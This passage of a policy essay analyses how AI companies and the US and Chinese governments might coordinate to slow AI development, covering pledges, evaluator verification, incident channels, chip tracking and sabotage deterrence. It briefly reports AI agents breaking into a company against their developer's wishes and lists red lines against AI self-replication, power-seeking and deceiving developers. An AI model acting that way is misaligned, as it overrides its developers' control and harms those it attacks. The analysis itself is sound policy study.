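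On this reasoning, Anthropic's rivals learned more from its delay in November than from its head's essay in September. But the calls also had some downside for the companies. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges worried some of their customers. OpenAI had also decided not to sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

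Many people who read the pledges still took them for a ploy. One user wrote "I really hope Google crushes them" under Amodei's announcement in November, which is also what the title of the Chinese article means. Another complained that OpenAI kept asking the whole industry to slow down so that its own models would look better by comparison. A few hostile comments are poor evidence of public opinion, but they illustrate the weak point in Lewis's account of common knowledge, which is that people who all see the same announcement can draw different conclusions from it. Some concluded that AI was dangerous, and others that two companies were in commercial trouble.

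The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind the calls. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and competition for staff and customers makes the others copy them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. But Amodei concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to develop AI faster as well as a race on safety, and he considers its safety standards far too low to justify this.

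### Checking a company without helping its rivals

METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how hard verification between companies is. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR disclosed the redactions and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

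A rival deciding whether to hold back would want to know how fast Anthropic is moving and why, which is the information Anthropic has most reason to hide. This was less of a problem for the superpowers in 1972, because each could count the other's missile silos by satellite without learning how to build better missiles.

An evaluator might avoid the problem by acting like the mediator in the electronic mail game. If METR had full access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, it could tell each only whether the other was keeping its promises. Each would then have to trust METR instead of its competitor. Anthropic has written that evaluators should hold no shares in the companies they assess. But it acknowledged in September that there were no standards yet for what evaluators could see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use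 AI, so it benefits from the industry's growth.

Even a perfect evaluator may not deter cheating. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from inside. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replied that those officials have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Suppose a company gains 2 from breaking a promise, whether or not anyone finds out, and loses 8 if it is exposed. It does better to keep the promise whenever the chance of exposure is above one in four. If exposure brings only embarrassment, equal to a loss of 1, the company does better to break the promise even if METR is certain to find out.

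The companies would also need to agree on what to measure. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the industry use perplexity as a common measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published its own record at the same time, and METR calculated from it that the underlying error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If every company published such figures and an evaluator checked them, the companies could all see who was speeding up. But one number would not capture every dangerous ability, and each company would have to reveal how far ahead or behind it was.

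### Pledges that bind only if others join

A company that fears being the only one to stop could promise to stop if the others do. Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Protesters have since asked the heads of AI companies to make such promises formally.

In the original assurance game, where joint restraint is worth 4 to each side and joint racing 2, A should restrain only if it is at least two-thirds confident that B will. Suppose A can sign a pledge that takes effect only if B signs too. If B signs, both restrain and A gets 4. If B does not, the pledge never takes effect, both race and A gets 2, the same as if it had not signed. Signing cannot make A worse off, so A does not have to guess what B believes.

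An enforced pledge also works in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither side can get the extra payoff from racing alone. Without enforcement, either side can still race after signing. In the assurance game, A should then keep its word only if it is at least two-thirds confident that B will. A no longer has to judge what B thinks of the danger, only whether B is keeping its promise, which an inspector can at least check.

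A refusal to sign would also be informative. Grace pointed out that nobody can tell from watching a race whether the racers want to win or are only afraid to stop. A company that is only afraid to stop has no reason to refuse a pledge with good enforcement, so one that refuses probably either expects to win or doubts that anyone can enforce the terms.

With more than two companies, the pledge has to specify how many must sign for it to take effect. Suppose there are five, and each is 80 per cent likely to sign, independently of the others. A pledge that needs all five takes effect 33 per cent of the time, one that needs four 74 per cent, and one that needs three 94 per cent. But with a lower threshold, more companies may stay outside the pledge and keep racing, which makes signing riskier for the rest.

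Companies have made conditional promises before, in looser terms. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead, but left the exact conditions for later. Its 2025 safety framework, by contrast, allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If other companies had similar clauses, one careless company could free all of them to relax their requirements.

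Antitrust law complicates any joint pledge in the United States. It bars competitors from agreeing to restrict supply, and a court could treat an agreement to delay new models as such a restriction. A single company may delay its own model and publicly explain why. The companies can therefore make their fears common knowledge with much less legal risk than they would face by agreeing on a response. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to address safety. Both can be right, because using evaluators and delaying models unilaterally require no exemption, while a shared limit on the pace of development probably does.

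A law like the one Amodei outlined would avoid the difficulty because it would bind every American company at once. Each company would need to know only that its rivals faced the same penalties, not what they privately thought of the danger. Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026, and an American law would not bind companies in China.

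## The United States and China: official recognition of AI danger

A slowdown that bound only American companies would give Chinese ones a chance to catch up, so a lasting limit on the most capable AI probably needs both governments. Each has said publicly that AI carries risks, and each knows the other has said so. By early December 2026 this had produced a dialogue and an agreement to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but no limit on how fast either country develops AI. They have also published different accounts of what they agreed.

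### What both sides had signed before 2026

On 1 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and mentioned both misuse and loss of control. The US and Chinese governments could each see the other's name under the text, so the declaration was close to a public event, but it committed the signatories only to research and more meetings.

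The two countries did not both sign at either of the next two summits. In Seoul in May 2024, China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed and the United States refused. By then Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president, and Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in his summit speech. Common knowledge between two governments can lapse when one of them changes, because the new leaders may not accept what the old ones signed.

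Biden and President Xi Jinping made a narrower commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published summaries. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the president considered open lines of communication vital to managing the rivalry (The White House, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Neither side could verify that the other was keeping the promise, but neither had much reason to break it. The commitment may have eased each side's fear that the other would automate its launch decisions to react faster, and so push it to do the same.

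Scientists from both countries went further than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023, brought together Western researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Chinese ones such as Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed five red lines. No AI system should

- copy or improve itself without human approval;
- seek power;
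- help people build weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out serious cyberattacks on its own;
- deceive its developers.

In Venice that September, they warned that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for humanity, and called for research on verification. Such meetings can matter by giving two governments the same theory of a danger, as the example of the physicists who advised Gorbachev shows. But a scientist's signature does not show what his government believes, and American officials cannot easily tell how much influence the Chinese participants have.

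### The Washington summit

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026). Officials met just before Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

The White House published the American terms in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). As quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round to be held by November. The two countries also agreed on "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese terms, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), are almost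 identical but refer to AI instead of SI. Because both governments published these two points, each can be confident that the other accepts them and knows that both do.

Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. An "SI incident" could therefore involve an ordinary system, and the new dialogue is not necessarily about AI that far exceeds the best humans. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese list of outcomes kept "AI". CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported only that Beijing respected the change and attached importance to it. The disagreement is trivial, but it shows that one side can announce an agreement the other has not quite confirmed.

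Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some people have compared the incident channel to a Cold War "red telephone". He found it unclear which incidents would qualify and how much each side would tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. However, the published terms do not define an incident.

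Unless the two governments define which incidents to report, silence on the channel is weak evidence that none has occurred. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious AI incident in China in a given year. If China would report such an incident only half the time, a year without a report should lower that estimate to about 5 per cent. If the two governments had agreed on exactly what to report, and China would comply 95 per cent of the time, it should fall to about 0.6 per cent.

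The channel could be most useful if AI agents developed in one country broke into computers in the other without orders. The victim might think the attack was deliberate, and the other government could explain that it was an accident. But a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing, as Schelling pointed out about bombers. A convincing explanation would need evidence, such as records of what the agents did, and these could expose the developer's methods.

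At the summit, the two countries also agreed to work faster on crisis communication between their militaries. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the results as no major breakthrough, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### What Trump and Xi said about the danger

Trump's remarks leave it unclear whether he sees a serious danger. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, Trump told reporters that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). He added that "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation might be necessary, but AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he expected winning the race to help with the risks.

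On 24 September Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic with Xi but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". He wrote that this was China's position too, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). According to the Chinese foreign ministry's summary of that day's talks, Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) set the two statements side by side and noted that the White House had not yet published its own summary.

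Trump may have told Xi something different from what he told American voters. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a similar split between the private talks and the president's public position. A leader who fears being called weak has good reason to do this, as Kennedy did when he privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. But Kennedy's promise was specific, and the Soviets could see whether he kept it. Xi cannot check a private remark about the future of humanity in that way, and he can also read what Trump says in public.

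Chinese officials have been more consistent. In Washington, Xi told Trump that people must keep AI under their control. Afterwards, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). These statements are also weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, because China gains from cooperation on AI whether or not its leaders fear the technology. A country that is behind benefits if the country ahead slows down, and talk of safety may help China persuade other governments to adopt its models and standards.

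"Misuse and abuse" of AI is also a different danger from losing control of it. Police and courts can punish a criminal who uses AI, so someone who worries only about misuse might reasonably regard the Department of Justice as a guardrail, but they can do little about a system that has escaped its developers. If Trump is thinking of misuse and Xi of loss of control, they could both sign a statement about AI risk without having common knowledge of either danger.

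### Shenzhen and Bessent's account

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to work together against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but also that the leaders had not discussed what superintelligence meant.

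On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI. He accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry recorded him as calling for cooperation on super intelligence but described no specific mechanism. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the two leaders' positions as contrasting.

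The United States can oppose global rules and still want a deal with China. It and the Soviet Union negotiated most of their arms control between themselves. But Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already warned in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", so it is uncertain how much a deal could include.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most concrete claim a day later. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering only "major" military actions. A rule about every decision would affect drones and missile defences that have to react within seconds, while a rule about major operations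 might change nothing that either military does now.

Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention any such agreement. The table compares what each side reported about the two autumn summits.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Calling the technology "super intelligence" (September) | Agreed | Beijing "respects" the term |
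| Jointly preventing misuse and abuse (September) | Not among the announced terms for the dialogue and channel | Agreed, according to Wang |
| Guardrails (November) | Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" | No specific mechanism |
| Humans involved in military decisions (November) | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not in Xinhua's account |

The two leaders could still have reached an understanding about military decisions at their meeting. The Jupiter bargain was real, although neither government published it. But Bessent announced this understanding on television, so secrecy cannot explain why the Chinese account omits it. Xinhua may have left it out to keep the article short, or Xi may have spoken more generally than Bessent reported. The 2024 promise about nuclear weapons was narrower, but it is better evidence of common knowledge because both governments published it.

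China's public debate has also moved beyond misuse. In the same month *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an article on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI would improve itself faster and faster until it far surpassed people. Western analysts read *Qiushi* closely, so American officials can know that the idea has reached the party's press, and Chinese officials can expect them to know it. But the article does not set policy, and the prospect of an intelligence explosion is a reason for caution only if a government thinks it would lose control of the result, since a government that expects to keep control has a reason to get there first.

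The United States kept trying to stay ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between this and the agreement on military decisions. He is right about that agreement, since the leading country would give up little by joining it, but a limit on development would require the United States to give up some of its lead.

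### Amodei's ladder and what verification would require

In his September essay, Amodei described a ladder of possible agreements with authoritarian governments, from bans on narrow uses of AI to a pause in its development. In general, the more an agreement restrains countries, the more one could gain by secretly breaking it, and the better the verification has to be. The table gives an example from each end of the ladder and some agreements that could lie in between.

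| Agreement | What each side would have to check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a narrow use, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons | How the other's military command works | Neither side will open it to inspectors |
| Notice of serious incidents | Whether the other has hidden any | An incident inside one laboratory may leave no outside trace |
| Common safety tests | The models themselves | Inspectors might learn how to copy them |
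| Limit on the pace of progress | Computing power, training methods and results | Better methods can replace computing power |
| Pause | That nobody is training a powerful model anywhere | Inspectors must account for nearly all advanced chips |

A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is the hardest of these to verify from outside, but it may work anyway because a government that wants to keep control of its own weapons gains almost nothing by cheating. In the earlier example of treaty cheating, the gain was 2 and the loss if exposed was 8, so a one-in-five chance of exposure was enough to deter cheating. If the gain from secretly training a superintelligence during a pause is 24 and the loss if exposed is still 8, the chance of exposure has to be at least three in four.

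Inspectors could use the physical side of AI to verify a pause. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and large data centres use so much electricity and cooling that satellites can find them. But a satellite cannot tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way round this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), in three parts:

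1. Chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, and inspectors check that the snapshots match it.
3. Governments track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

The third part may be the hardest for the United States and China to carry out. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, which helps, but companies have already sold millions of them. Bessent noted that China is trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was still many years behind.

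A country could break a pause on AI training with a small share of its chips. If it has a million advanced chips and a forbidden training run needs 10,000, inspectors have to account for more than 99 per cent of them. If better methods make training three times as efficient, the run needs only about 3,300 chips, and inspectors can miss no more than a third of 1 per cent. A verification system that is good enough when a pause begins may therefore become inadequate later, unless the pause also covers research on training methods, which is much harder to detect than a data centre.

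Inspection also reveals secrets, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic showed. The problem is worse between rival governments, because each will suspect the other's inspectors of spying. A government that is ahead in AI has more to lose from revealing secrets, so the United States might resist the inspections a pause would need even if it trusted China to keep the agreement.

### Deterrence by sabotage

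Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals could restrain one another without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

In MAIM, a state that tries to build superintelligence threatens its rivals because it may dominate them if it succeeds, and everyone may suffer if it loses control. A rival that finds out will therefore sabotage the project, first by spying and cyberattacks that spoil the training, and if necessary by attacking the data centres. The first state expects this, so it does not try. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already roughly describes the leading powers' position. To make it more stable, they recommend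 building data centres away from cities, making clear which acts would bring which response, and giving rivals more information about AI projects.

MAIM does not need common knowledge of the danger from AI. A Chinese government that thought superintelligence perfectly safe would still have a reason to stop the United States from getting it first. But if state A is preparing a bid and state B wants to deter it, they need to know several other things:

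- B must find out about the project in time, and know roughly how close it is to success.
- A must believe that B will find out and can stop the project.
- Both must have a similar idea of which projects would provoke an attack.
- A must believe that B will leave its ordinary AI work alone, because otherwise A gains no safety by holding back.

Most of these are first-order beliefs, as in nuclear deterrence. The third comes closest to requiring common knowledge, because A has to judge where B draws the line and B has to know that A understands it.

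Sabotage is a much weaker threat than nuclear retaliation. Suppose A gains 10 if it builds superintelligence and loses 2 if B wrecks the project. A is deterred only if it thinks sabotage is more than 83 per cent likely to succeed. In the earlier nuclear example, an attacker stood to gain 5 or lose 100, so a 5 per cent chance of retaliation was enough. If A thinks sabotage is 80 per cent likely to succeed, it will go ahead. That attempt will probably fail, but A can rebuild, and the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 67 per cent.

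The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would struggle to judge how far a rival's project had got. A breakthrough in methods might leave no visible sign, and a state that fears sabotage has a strong reason to hide its work or spread it over many sites.

Poor information could lead to unnecessary attacks as well as missed ones. If failing to stop a real bid for dominance would do B 100 units of harm, and the risk of war from attacking amounts to 20 units of harm on average, B does better to attack any project it thinks is more than 20 per cent likely to be such a bid. Many of those projects would be ordinary commercial work. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation also doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under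 mutual assured destruction, a government threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it can wait until it is sure, whereas MAIM requires it to attack first, on the basis of a forecast.

Threatening sabotage also raises the problem of the secret doomsday machine. A cyberattack often depends on a flaw that the victim would repair once it knew about it, so B can announce that it is able to stop A but can't prove it without losing that ability. Missiles don't have this problem, because A can count them without being able to disarm them.

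A defender of MAIM can answer that the alternative may be worse. If governments don't trust each other enough to pause, and each would be terrified by a rival's superintelligence, they will consider sabotage whether or not anyone has proposed it as a strategy. This is a fair reason to prepare for such a crisis and agree on red lines beforehand, but not to rely on sabotage to restrain rivals. The conditions that would make sabotage reliable, such as good information about each other's projects, would also make a negotiated limit easier to enforce.

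### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The atomic bomb became public knowledge in a single day in August 1945. Each later test was a distinct event that other governments could often detect. In September 1949, for example, American planes collected fallout from the first Soviet bomb. Experts disagreed about how a nuclear war would affect the climate, but by the 1960s the American and Soviet governments both accepted that a few hundred large bombs would destroy a country, so their leaders could assume they meant the same danger when they discussed it.

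No comparable event has settled the argument about AI. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into a company against their developer's wishes, and governments everywhere could read about it. But concluding from that incident that AI could end humanity takes a further inference, which many informed people do not make. Lewis's account of common knowledge requires both governments to draw the same conclusion, and that step is weak here.

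AI is also very valuable to those who build it. Neither superpower lost customers by stopping nuclear tests in the atmosphere, whereas a pause in AI would delay products, medical research and military uses that both governments want. In the earlier example of a shared loss, a side was better off holding back only if its own racing added more than 10 percentage points to the risk. If commercial gains raise the benefit of racing from 2 to 6, that threshold rises to 30 points. A president who thinks the harms critics fear won't happen will race in either case.

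Nuclear weapons were also easier to limit than AI once governments had decided to do so. States owned all of them, and inspectors could watch workers cut up missiles. Private companies develop most advanced AI, and anyone can copy a model once its developer publishes it. If the United States and China agreed to pause AI development, people around the world would still have the Chinese models they have already downloaded.

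The comparison is still useful in two respects. First, advanced chips are physical objects that come from few factories, a little like enriched uranium, so governments can count them. Second, the early record of cooperation on nuclear weapons was no better than the record on AI so far. After the Baruch Plan failed, the superpowers took until 1963 to ban even the tests easiest to detect.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could make their common knowledge more useful by publishing an identical sentence about human control of military decisions, as the two governments did about nuclear weapons in 2024, and by defining which incidents they will report. Neither step would require inspectors or slow down any company. A joint sentence about the risk of losing control of AI would be harder to get. The history of the 1985 statement on nuclear war suggests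 that such a sentence would help most if it came with aims for negotiations, since the repetitions of that statement in 2022 and 2026 had no such aims and led to no limits.
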